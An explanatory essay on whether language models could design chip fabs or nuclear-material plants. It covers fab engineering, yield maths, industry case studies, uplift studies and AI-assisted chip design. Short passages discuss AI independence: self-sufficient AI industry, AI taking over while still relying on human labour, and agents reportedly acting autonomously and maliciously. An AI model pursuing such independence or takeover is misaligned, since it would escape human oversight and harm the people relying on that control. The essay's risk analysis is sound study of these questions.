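# Could Current Language Models Design a Chip Plant or a Nuclear Weapons Programme? The Evidence and What It Means for Risk

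## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to answer questions, write software and carry out technical jobs that can run for hours. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers now study whether these models could make very destructive projects, such as building nuclear weapons, easier. A separate concern involves computer chip factories, because AI systems run on chips and would need a way to make more of them to carry on without people. Some writers on AI risk answer both concerns by saying that today's models cannot design a chip factory, a uranium enrichment plant, a plutonium-producing reactor or a nuclear weapon.

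That answer may well be right, but it combines several claims that different people make for different reasons, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Who makes the claim, and in what form

Carter Musheno puts the claim most plainly in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 policy article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He grants that AI may help with particular parts of nuclear weapons development, but writes that it "does not give an ordinary person the ability to produce nukes in their basement", because a model cannot supply enriched uranium, precision manufacturing, specialised facilities or the authority of a state. This claim is about whether ordinary people could produce a weapon, and it leaves open whether a model could draw up a sound design. Musheno also accepts that AI may remove obstacles for actors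 who already have laboratories, infrastructure or a government behind them.

Nuclear security specialists hold a related view that the model's design skill hardly matters. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, judge that a non-state group probably couldn't build a modern nuclear weapon. They think such a group might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public, so the main barrier is getting the nuclear material. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also considers access to material a bigger barrier than knowledge in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both documents grew out of the same series of workshops, which the Forum funded.

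A third version of the claim concerns information. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan* that a model is only as good as its training data, so a model that never had access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal. This is a strong argument about recalling secrets, but a weaker one about what a model might work out from open science. Allison and Herzog (2025) take the other side on that second question in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They argue that developers have commercial reasons to make models good at mathematics, coding and science, and that this general skill carries over to weapons work that nobody trained the model for. In their worst case, leading systems might rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. They present this as a possibility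 to plan for, and describe their numerical model of proliferation as a way to structure the analysis, not as a prediction.

AI forecasters also make the claim, in a different context. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could maintain and multiply themselves without human labour. She wrote that running such an industrial base would take capabilities that AIs "clearly don't possess today", but she thinks it more likely than not that such a system will exist within ten years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her as an example of a wider habit among forecasters of reasoning from automated research to spectacular technology without thinking enough about what it takes to build it.

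People who work in chip factories raise a version of the same objection. The author of *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* has more than three years' experience applying AI in these factories. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals people at almost all mental work. The author estimates that even if humanoid robots became available tomorrow, chip manufacturing would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year, compared with a baseline of 7 per cent. The author is fairly confident about where the bottlenecks lie but much less confident about what AGI could do. The claim is about pace, so it could be true even if models designed chip factories perfectly well.

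### The plants themselves

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, thin discs on which its machines build up circuits layer by layer. A foundry is a company or fab that makes chips to other firms' designs. Foundries show that designing a chip and designing a chip plant are separate trades. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee, notes that Google designs its own AI chips, but the bottleneck for making such chips is the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

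The nuclear plants in a weapons programme produce fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Such plants also have civilian uses, mainly generating electricity. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the form that uranium weapons and most power reactors depend on. An enrichment plant raises that share without a chain reaction, by separating atoms that are almost identical chemically but differ slightly in weight.

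Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and a plutonium-producing reactor is one run to make plutonium. The plutonium stays in the highly radioactive used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically.

The phrase "enrichment reactor", common in casual discussion, doesn't describe a real kind of plant. Enrichment happens in an enrichment plant and plutonium production in a reactor, and an engineer who had mastered one would still have to learn most of the other. The usual wording of the claim also includes the reactor but omits reprocessing, without which the reactor's plutonium is of no use for a weapon.

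### Five things that "can design" may mean

Suppose someone asks a language model to design a brewery. The least that could count as success is recalling facts, such as what mashing is, what yeast does and why brewers boil the liquid before fermenting it. The next level is a concept, a few pages in which the model sets out an annual output, a list of vessels in the right order, a floor sketch and a rough budget. Thousands of published descriptions of breweries resemble this one, and a competent brewer might find nothing wrong with it.

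A complete engineering design is the set of drawings, calculations and specifications from which contractors could build without having to ask what the designer meant. It specifies the diameter and slope of every pipe. The floor can bear the tanks when they are full, the boiler can heat them, the drains can take what they spill, and the safety valves suit the pressures. Everything also has to suit the local water, the building code and the equipment that suppliers sell. If the client wants a larger tank, the floor has to be thicker and the foundations perhaps deeper, and somebody has to find every sheet that the change affects. Much of the necessary information is specific to one site and appears in no text that a model could have learned from.

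Then people have to build the brewery and commission it, which means bringing the finished plant into working order. A pump may arrive with the wrong fitting, or a weld may leak. The cooling system may take twice as long as calculated, and someone must find out whether the calculation, the installation or the temperature sensor is at fault. Operating the brewery is a separate task, because the beer has to taste the same in November as it did in March even though the barley, the water and half the staff have changed.

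A model could do well at facts and concept but fail at everything after that, and a reader couldn't tell this from its concept alone. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* retells the story of an undergraduate who used public information to design a nuclear weapon in 1976, but the student produced only a paper design. The five abilities also don't strictly build on one another. Many excellent head brewers could not calculate the load on a floor. Similarly, software might run part of a fab very well, but that wouldn't show that it could design one.

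The sources quoted above are talking about different abilities. Khlaaf's argument is about recall, the CSIS passage on basements is about building and operating, and Cotra is talking about operating, repairing and expanding an entire industry. The statement that a model "cannot design a fab" could be true if "design" means the complete engineering design and false if it means the concept, so two people could argue over it without disagreeing about any fact.

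### Helping people and acting alone

How capable a model must be also depends on what the people working with it contribute. A model that helps an engineering team can be wrong fairly often and still be useful if the team catches its mistakes, but a model acting alone has to get every part right or detect its own errors.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a more independent kind of system. This future AI works on its own for days or weeks, orders materials, directs experiments and gives instructions to people. It can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, but it has no body, so people or machines must still do the physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss a halfway case in which an AI directs unskilled workers who wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Lee accepts that this could become possible a decade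 or more before robots can do everything that people do, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers. These workers would supply only physical labour, whereas an engineer with an AI assistant supplies the judgement and uses the model to fill gaps.

The differences among human users are just as large. A novice cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one, whereas an expert group can, and may need help with only one difficult part of the work. An established company has suppliers, capital and records of its earlier projects, while a state can add secrecy, legal authority and funding that doesn't depend on profit. The United States already plans to use AI in its nuclear weapons complex. Scientific American describes a project under the Department of Energy's Genesis programme for an automated system that would help to schedule weapons-related experiments, steer them in real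 time and run diagnostics. These tasks don't require a model that could design a weapon unaided. The differences among users also explain how CSIS can dismiss the idea of a bomb built in a basement and, in the same article, treat Allison and Herzog's warning with respect, since their argument is about states that already have scientists and industry.

### Tacit knowledge, uplift and threat models

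Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and pass on in person, and that documents do not fully convey. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which people can easily write down and communicate. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know very particular things about which machine needs which settings. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on exactly this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems may learn an unfamiliar job as a person would, by reading, trying, doing it badly and trying again.

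Research on whether models can acquire tacit knowledge is mixed, partly because the term covers more than one thing. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can draw out tacit knowledge from experts' decisions and help to pass it on to novices. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites work by Collins and Thorne on how scientists decide which papers to take seriously. They argue that such judgements rest on knowledge that forms in conversation within small, closed groups of experts, where language models cannot at present reach it. The two findings are compatible, because a fab's owner could train a model on records of what its engineers do, which an outsider could not. Allison and Herzog cite a 2025 work by Budding when they suggest that AI may compress tacit knowledge. But Budding's argument, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* summarises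 it, is that a model's internal structure can meet one philosopher's definition of the term, which does not show that a model can teach anyone to run a difficult machine.

Uplift means how much better a given actor does with a model than with the tools that actor already had. A model that knows a great deal gives no uplift if a search engine would have served equally well, while a model that could never finish the job itself can still give a lot. "The model cannot design the plant" and "the model gives no uplift" are therefore separate claims. CSIS reports figures from two biology studies. In one, non-experts using a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work.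 The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot settle what current ones would do, but the brewery example illustrates the same gap between writing a plan and carrying it out.

A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause which harm, and how. The choice of threat model can determine whether plant design matters. The workshops behind the Frontier Model Forum update concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of facilities, partly because studying weapons development would have required classified information. Someone who steals material doesn't need to design an enrichment plant, but a state that intends to produce its own in secret, the case that worries Allison and Herzog, needs a working one. As of January 2026, the Forum still listed shared threat models among the things that AI developers and nuclear experts had yet to develop.

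Whether models can design these plants matters for two reasons, which require different evidence. One is misuse: people might use AI to obtain weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes this worry as models giving users dangerous technical knowledge. Partial ability is concerning here if the user can supply the rest. The other reason is AI independence, meaning AI systems that no longer need people to make their chips and generate their power. Partial ability is not enough for independence, because a single missing skill anywhere in the chain would leave the systems dependent on whoever has it. Systems that depend on people are not necessarily under their control, and Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over while still relying on human labour. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that the systems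 of the day could not cause humanity to lose control, though Axios adds that some AI agents have since acted autonomously and maliciously.

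## What it takes to design and start up a chip plant

The case for or against AI independence depends partly on how hard it is to design a chip plant and get it working. The work starts with choosing a manufacturing process, then moves to the building, the machines, the recipes and the first test wafers. Engineers then slowly improve the yield, which is the share of chips that work, before volume production begins. Much of the knowledge for the early stages is published or for sale. The later stages depend on knowledge that a few companies keep secret, and on knowledge that engineers can gain only by making wafers in the new plant.

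### Process, building and machines

The company first decides what kind of chip to make. The industry labels its processes with lengths such as 28 or 2 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), though at the leading edge these labels no longer match the size of any particular part. The choice depends on what customers want, what a finished wafer will cost and which type of transistor the plant will build. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up circuits. Companies describe new ones in conference papers and patents, so an outsider can find out what they look like, but the company that developed a transistor keeps the full sequence for making it. A newcomer must develop its own sequence or obtain one from somebody else, as Rapidus did. The Japanese government set out to turn Rapidus into a maker of 2-nanometre chips. Jacobs (2026), in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip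 plans*, reports that IBM researchers transferred key elements of their process to Rapidus, and that the two companies are still tuning it for volume production.

The building is the part of the job that most resembles ordinary engineering. A chip plant needs a clean room, where filters remove almost all dust from the air and the floor hardly vibrates. It also needs steady power, extremely pure water and a large range of gases and chemicals. Specialist engineering firms sell the service of designing all this. The standards for clean rooms are public, but equipment makers generally tell only their customers exactly what power, cooling and exhaust each machine requires. The designers therefore can't finish designing the building until the company has chosen its machines.

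A chip plant needs a great many machines. Rapidus expected about 230 by the end of March 2025, its chairman Tetsuro Higashi said in The Japan News' *Mass Production of Rapidus Advanced Semiconductors From 2027* (2025). Different machines lay down thin films, etch parts of them away, implant atoms that change how silicon conducts, and clean or measure the wafer. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns with light. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* explains the two most important kinds. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with wavelengths such as 193 nanometres, and the "immersion" version puts a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print difficult patterns in fewer steps. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

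Equipment makers publish brochures and some performance figures, but they keep the internal designs secret, and their own engineers help install and repair the machines at the customer's plant. Someone can therefore specify a lithography machine correctly without knowing how to build one. That is enough for a company with a supplier, but AI systems that had to replace the whole industry would also need to know how to build the machine.

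### Recipes and first wafers

A leading-edge wafer goes through about a thousand steps over several months. Each step has a process recipe, which is the settings and sequence a machine uses to carry it out. Making all the steps work together is called process integration. It is difficult because the steps affect one another, so engineers can't optimise each recipe separately. The heat that one layer needs can shift atoms that an earlier step implanted, and a gas that cuts a clean hole through one film may damage the film below.

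Nobody outside the fab has all the information needed for this stage. Equipment makers supply starting recipes, and materials suppliers know what is in their light-sensitive coatings and polishing liquids but may not tell even the fab. The fab knows which combination works. Textbooks cover the physics and give simplified sequences, but companies treat the final recipes as trade secrets.

The engineers then run test wafers, and from this point their most important information comes from the plant itself. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* lists measurements from Rapidus's first test wafers, including the voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct and the current it carries when on and leaks when off. Engineers can tell from a bad reading that something went wrong, but often not which of several hundred earlier steps caused it. They change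 a setting, run more wafers and wait for the result.

A foundry also needs these measurements for its process design kit, the information customers use to check whether the process can make their chip. Customers normally get the kit under a confidentiality agreement. The kit describes what a particular process does, so a foundry can't complete it until the process is stable.

### Why yield is so hard to predict from a design

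The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land on a wafer at random, independently of one another, and that one is enough to ruin a chip. If a wafer has D fatal defects per square centimetre and a chip has an area of A square centimetres, the average chip has D × A defects. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events, gives the probability that a chip has none at all, which is the yield Y:

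Y = exp(−D × A)

Here exp(−x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. A large AI chip has an area of about 8 square centimetres. If D is 0.1, the average chip has 0.8 defects and the yield is about 45 per cent. If D is 1, the average chip has 8 defects and the yield falls to about 0.03 per cent. Roughly sixty of these chips fit on a standard wafer 30 centimetres across, so a fab gets about 27 working chips per wafer when D is 0.1 and about one per fifty wafers when D is 1.

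The design of the chip fixes A, but a reader can learn very little about D from the design of the plant. Suppose that a thousand steps contribute equally to the defects. To reach D = 0.1, each step can add only one fatal defect per 10,000 square centimetres, or one in about fourteen wafers. At D = 1, each step adds one in about a wafer and a half. The second fab might have the same drawings and machines as the first. The difference might come from a worn seal that sheds particles, a trace of metal in one batch of a chemical, or a machine that behaves differently for an hour after cleaning. Nobody can see these in a plan. A language model could easily write "target defect density: 0.1" in a design document, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the defect density the plant would achieve.

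Real yields can be higher than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched, and because designers of large chips include spare circuits that keep some damaged chips usable. Yields can also be lower, because the formula covers only random defects. If two layers don't line up, or every transistor leaks too much current, the yield can be zero even on a wafer with no random defects.

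Even after reaching a good yield, the fab has to maintain it while machines age and suppliers change their materials. In Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026), Kazuyoshi Saito, an analyst at IwaiCosmo Securities, calls this extremely difficult and adds that even Samsung has struggled. The knowledge for this last stage is in the fab's logs, maintenance routines and staff, and companies rarely publish even their yields.

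### Copying a plant that works: Intel and TSMC

The most reliable way to start a new fab is to copy one the company already owns. Intel calls its rule for this Copy Exactly. It develops a process at one site, and its other fabs duplicate everything that might affect the result, including the machine models, the settings, the sources of chemicals and details of the pipework. Engineers may not change something just because the change looks harmless.

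The rule suggests that some of the best-informed people in the industry did not trust their own documents to list everything that matters. It doesn't prove that the missing knowledge is impossible to write down, since copying a pipe may be cheaper than finding out whether its length matters. The method also works only when there is a working process to copy. Intel's 10-nanometre process ran years late because the company had trouble developing it. Intel remains the only US-based company that can make the most advanced chips. Its new Arizona fabs began operating in 2025, but it has not yet announced a major outside customer for its foundry business, according to VietnamPlus' *TSMC công bố đầu tư thêm 100 tỷ USD tại Mỹ* (2026).

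TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has copied one of its own processes at a new plant in Phoenix, Arizona. It announced the project in 2020 with a budget of $12 billion and broke ground in 2021. The first fab entered volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). It used N4, which TSMC was already running in Taiwan. So a company with a proven process, experienced staff and waiting customers still needed about three years from groundbreaking to volume production. The US government finalised up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans in November 2024, when the plant was already starting up.

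TSMC's Arizona plant has done well. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reports that TSMC told a visiting Taiwanese minister it was surprised by how smoothly the trial run went, and that the site made a profit of NT$16.14 billion (US$514 million) in 2025, its first full year of mass production. TSMC doesn't publish a yield for the plant, but its customers have given indirect evidence by describing volumes that would hardly make commercial sense if the yield were poor. According to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026), AMD said at a ceremony in December 2026 that it had shipped millions of server processors from Arizona, and Apple said it expected more than 100 million chips from the state that year.

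The plant still depends heavily on people and firms elsewhere. TSMC has had trouble getting visas for staff from abroad, and it wants its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment to follow it to the United States. Its Arizona chips also go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which connects finished chips so that they can work together. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026) relays a claim from unnamed industry sources that a power cut at a gas supplier in the third quarter of 2025 stopped production for several hours and ruined several thousand wafers. If that is right, improving the plant's recipes could not have prevented the loss.

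TSMC's second Arizona fab gives some idea of how long the later stages take for a company that has built fabs before. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) puts the arrival of the machines in the fourth quarter of 2026, and *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to start mass production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC's Arizona programme has grown to $265 billion, for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

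### Rapidus, a newcomer with money and a licence to learn

Rapidus is closer to a test of what a company can do with everything except experience. It began in 2022 with no manufacturing record, and the Japanese government has since raised its research and development support for the company to $15 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors* gives an estimate of about ¥4 trillion for the investment needed to reach about 25,000 wafers a month. All backers together had committed ¥1.7 trillion of that by February 2026.

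Rapidus relied on experienced people as well as IBM's documents. The Japan News' *Rapidus' 2nm Chip Mass Production 'Progressing as Expected'* (2025) reported that the company sent about 150 engineers to IBM in the United States for training, and that about half had returned by June 2025 to prepare the plant in Hokkaido. About ten IBM engineers have worked in Hokkaido. Rapidus has also hired many people who worked in the chip industry in the 1980s, when Japan had about half the world market.

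Rapidus moved quickly through the stages that money can buy. It started construction in September 2023, finished the clean room in 2024 and installed EUV machines that December. By June 2025 it had connected more than 200 tools, and in July, 22 months after construction started, it announced test wafers whose transistors had the expected electrical properties.

Progress then seems to have slowed. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, describes the step from single transistors to working memory cells as a considerably greater challenge. SRAM is the fast memory built into processors, and an advanced chip has hundreds of millions of its cells. By the same yield formula, if a chip has 300 million cells and one in 100 million fails at random, the average chip has three bad cells and only about 5 per cent of chips have none, so designers usually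 add spare cells. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Rapidus needed working SRAM cells by the summer of 2026 to stay on schedule, still had none in November, and was still struggling with dust and particles in its clean room. 聯合新聞網's *日本晶片國家隊前路坎坷 Rapidus 2奈米技術卡關…上市恐延宕*, which relays their account, adds that Rapidus would not discuss technical details but stood by its plan to begin mass production between October 2027 and March 2028.

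On 3 December 2026 Rapidus changed part of that plan. Some chips will still enter production in the year ending March 2028, but others will wait until the following year or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. The company says potential customers now want more demanding chips. Alto Adige's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that the changes have delayed the design kit for high-performance chips, which will probably bring the largest orders. TSMC, by contrast, reached stable production of 2-nanometre chips for Apple in the summer of 2026.

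By the end of 2026, Rapidus had the machines, the money and IBM's help but had not begun commercial production. It may still succeed, and a delay of a year or two would not be unusual in this industry. The reports about its memory cells are also anonymous.

### SMIC, which can't buy the best machines

SMIC, China's leading foundry, has experience, but export controls prevent it from getting EUV machines. The processor it made for Huawei's top phone of late 2025 was the most advanced Chinese-made chip at the time. Kwang and Lee cite the research firm SemiAnalysis, which judged that the chip performed about as well as the one in a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

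Without EUV, a fab can print one layer in several exposures. Immersion DUV machines can print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres with several, but the extra exposures cause more alignment errors and leave fewer working chips, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. SMIC doesn't publish yields for its most advanced chips, so outsiders can't say how many working chips it loses this way.

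China is also trying to make the machines itself. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that production of Chinese immersion DUV machines had begun. The plan is for five machines in 2026 and about twenty in 2027, according to bin.ua, citing The Information. ASML expects to deliver around 130 immersion systems in 2026 alone. SMIC has been testing one Chinese machine since September 2025. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and approving a new machine for mass production can take many months. China also has an EUV prototype, but it had produced no chips by August 2026 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

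Export controls make SMIC a less direct test of missing know-how than Rapidus, since any fab would suffer without the best machines. China's effort to build its own lithography machines is more informative. Chinese fabs already have ASML's DUV machines, and the country has large budgets and many trained engineers, yet it has only just reached small-scale production of a comparable model. Evidently, engineers who have a working machine still have a great deal to learn before they can build one. However, SMIC's phone chip shows that an experienced team can get further with older machines than its equipment list would suggest.

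### Old-generation and university fabs

All of these companies work at or near the limit of what anyone can make. The claim that models can't design a fab is much weaker for simpler plants. *Chips for America* (Yung and Harrison, 2025) describes chips with features of 28 nanometres or more as significantly cheaper and easier to produce. Cars and household appliances use many of them. University clean rooms are simpler still. Students there make basic devices with a few machines, and textbooks give complete process sequences.

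Small, simple chips can also be made in a dirtier plant. At D = 1, the defect density that left almost no working 8 cm² chips, about 90 per cent of 0.1 cm² chips work. A teaching laboratory needs only a few working devices, so it can accept a far lower yield.

The Chinese start-up Yuanjiwei shows how much faster the work can go at this end of the scale. It completed a pilot line in January 2026 and says it took little more than half a year to readjust all the equipment and optimise the process, according to TechNews' *中新創啟用首條 2D 半導體試產線！拚三年內擺脫 EUV、實現 5 奈米等效晶片* (2026). It already makes 500-nanometre-class chips to customers' designs, as CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) reports, and aims to reach 90 nanometres by the end of the year and the equivalent of 5 nanometres by 2029. These are the company's own claims, though the 500-nanometre service does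 exist. The comparison is also loose because Yuanjiwei uses sheets of material a few atoms thick in place of ordinary silicon.

Anyone who says a model can or can't design a fab should therefore say which kind. A sound design for a teaching laboratory would be a real achievement, but it would do little for AI independence, because frontier AI models are almost impossible to build without advanced chips, according to Yung and Harrison.

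### Could sensors record what the engineers know?

There is a serious argument that tacit knowledge in fabs is mostly data that nobody has recorded. For example, an engineer may know that a certain machine needs a slightly different setting after cleaning because they have noticed a pattern in temperatures, pressures and measurements. Sensors could record the same pattern, and software could learn it from enough examples. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of work because automating it is profitable, which fits this argument.

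Rapidus has built its plant partly around the idea that recorded data can replace long experience. Large chipmakers process wafers in batches for some steps, such as cleaning and heating, but Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step. Tom's Hardware explains that this produces more detailed data on each wafer, which algorithms can use to find problems and adjust the settings sooner. If the idea is right, Rapidus should eventually improve its yield faster than earlier newcomers did.

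The argument is strongest for a fab that already runs well. Its owner has years of logs that connect settings with results, and could use them to train a system that keeps the plant running or helps to copy it. A new process has no such history, and each round of new data uses up wafers and takes weeks. Sensors also record only what someone thought to measure. If a trace impurity is ruining chips and no instrument measures it, the logs will record the damage but not its cause until someone suspects the impurity and tests for it.

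The fab, the equipment makers and the materials suppliers each hold part of the data and have commercial reasons not to share it, so very little of it would appear in the mainly public text used to train a general-purpose model.

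## What AI does in chip design and chip manufacturing

Designing a chip is a separate trade from designing the fab that makes it. A chip designer delivers a layout, a computer file that gives the shape and position of everything the fab prints on each layer. The designer doesn't need the fab's process recipes, because the foundry's design kit describes how the transistors behave and which shapes the fab can print. News about "AI-designed chips" therefore describes work that relies on somebody else's fab.

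AI has advanced much further in chip design than in chip manufacturing, probably in large part because designs are quicker and cheaper to check. Software can test most of a digital chip design in minutes or hours, so a model can correct its mistakes and try again hundreds of times. A process engineer has to pay for a wafer and machine time to test a new recipe.

### Writing and checking hardware code

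Engineers design most digital chips by writing code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code specifies which values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. A simulator runs the code with a testbench, a second program that supplies inputs and checks the outputs. Other programs then convert the code into logic gates, position the gates, connect them with wires and check whether signals arrive in time.

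Language models write Verilog much as they write software, but software mostly runs line by line, while all the parts of a circuit work at once. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe the difficulties this caused for a chip-design agent built by their start-up, Verkor. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and try again. In one case the agent wrongly reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would give signals a shorter path through the chip. It corrected such errors only after reading timing reports from the design software.

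Models now do very well on the older tests of hardware code. VerilogEval has 156 tasks and RTLLM has 46, according to *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026), and most are small, self-contained circuits. *ChipBench* (2026) reports that MAGE, a system of cooperating agents, passes 95 per cent of VerilogEval but only 37 per cent of a new test that also covers debugging and writing the reference models that engineers use to check designs. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026), which has over 10,000 verified designs, also finds substantial room for improvement.

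*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced CVDP, the test with the most useful record over time. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, of which 783 passed the quality checks. The problems cover 13 kinds of task, and the model never sees the program that grades its answer. In June 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34 per cent of the code-generation problems at the first attempt. It solved 48 per cent of those that asked for code from a written specification, but only 6 per cent when it had to write the part of a testbench that decides whether the outputs are right. That is a serious weakness because, as Krishna and colleagues note, checking is often estimated to account for more than half the cost of a chip project.

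By March 2026 the best score on the problems meant for a single answer had risen to 59 per cent. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reports this result for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though the two studies may not have scored exactly the same problems. On the problems meant for agents, which have to find files and run programs themselves, no model scored above 48 per cent. Extra checking programs barely helped. With the basic set-up, Gemini ran a simulation in 27 per cent of its successful attempts and 8 per cent of its failed ones, so it often submitted code without simulating it. Stronger models released since then would probably score higher.

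### AlphaChip and the dispute over placement

Once the code is finished, designers have to decide where the parts go. Large blocks such as memories, called macros, are especially hard to place because a bad position for one can force long wires or crowding elsewhere. Google's AlphaChip, which isn't a language model, learns to place macros by trying many placements and adjusting towards those that score well, a method called reinforcement learning.

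AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. When all the macros are down, a conventional program positions the groups of smaller cells, and the system calculates a cost from the estimated length of the wires (W), how densely the parts are packed (D) and how congested the wiring is (C). In tests by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the figures correspond to this formula:

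cost = W + 0.5 × D + 0.5 × C

A lower cost gives a higher reward. The reward depends on the finished placement, so the system gets little guidance about which earlier moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises the method for needing a great many attempts to learn.

The cost is also only a rough guide to the quality of the finished chip. On one test processor, AlphaChip trained from scratch reached a cost of 0.85, which is better than a human expert's 1.16. But after the design software had completed both layouts, the human's layout had less than half as much total delay beyond the timing target.

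Google's researchers claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that the method took under six hours to produce placements "superior or comparable" to human ones on all key measures. They also claimed that it beat simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. The next year, a separate study at Google claimed that a properly built version of simulated annealing did better. Cheng and colleagues then tried to reproduce the *Nature* results, but Google had not released all the code and data, and still hadn't by November 2025.

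Google researchers replied to the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). According to Cheng and colleagues, the researchers objected that their critics' tests had skipped the pre-training on earlier chips, used too little computing power and older manufacturing processes, and perhaps stopped before the system had finished learning. These objections to the first tests were reasonable, so Cheng and colleagues ran new ones with the pre-trained version that Google had released, more computers, twice the suggested number of training rounds, and designs for 7-nanometre processes.

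AlphaChip still did worse overall in the new tests, although not on every measure. Across nine combinations of chip and process, simulated annealing found shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven and a lower cost-function value in six, while AlphaChip had better timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases. For one of these designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting a graphics chip as ten processors. Annealing used about 900, and a commercial program from Cadence used fewer than three.

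On public designs, the evidence favours the critics. Outsiders can't tell how well the method works on Google's own chips. Even if every claim in the *Nature* paper were right, AlphaChip would handle only one stage of chip design, and it starts from a circuit that somebody else has designed.

### Agents that carry a design through to a layout

Agents now run the whole sequence from a chip's description to its layout. *ASIC-Agent* (Allam, Mansour and Shalan, 2025) uses separate agents to write the code, check it, produce the layout and fit the result into a standard chip frame. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the system automated tasks of varying difficulty on a benchmark that the same team wrote.

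In March 2026, Verkor's Design Conductor went further, producing the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word requirements document. People supplied the document, the manuals and a trusted simulator for the agent to check its processor against. The design reached a calculated speed of 1.48 gigahertz, a little short of the required 1.6, and Verkor puts its performance roughly level with an Intel Celeron from 2011. When the document set no limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a significantly worse processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced human architects will remain critical.

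No fab could make this processor from its current layout, because Verkor used ASAP7, an academic 7-nanometre design kit that doesn't describe any company's production process. Tom's Hardware points out that the processor hasn't been physically made.

In May 2026 Verkor reported a harder project in *Design Conductor 2.0*. Critics had suggested that the models behind the first processor might have seen similar ones in their training data. This time the agent designed an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing a language model's working memory. Google had announced TurboQuant only in March, and Verkor knew of no existing hardware for it. Engineers gave the agent about a page of instructions, the research papers and a software version of the method. After 80 hours it had a design laid out for an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. It had tested the design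 in simulation on real data from a small language model, but only on very short inputs because it had few simulation servers. Verkor says that human review is now the main bottleneck.

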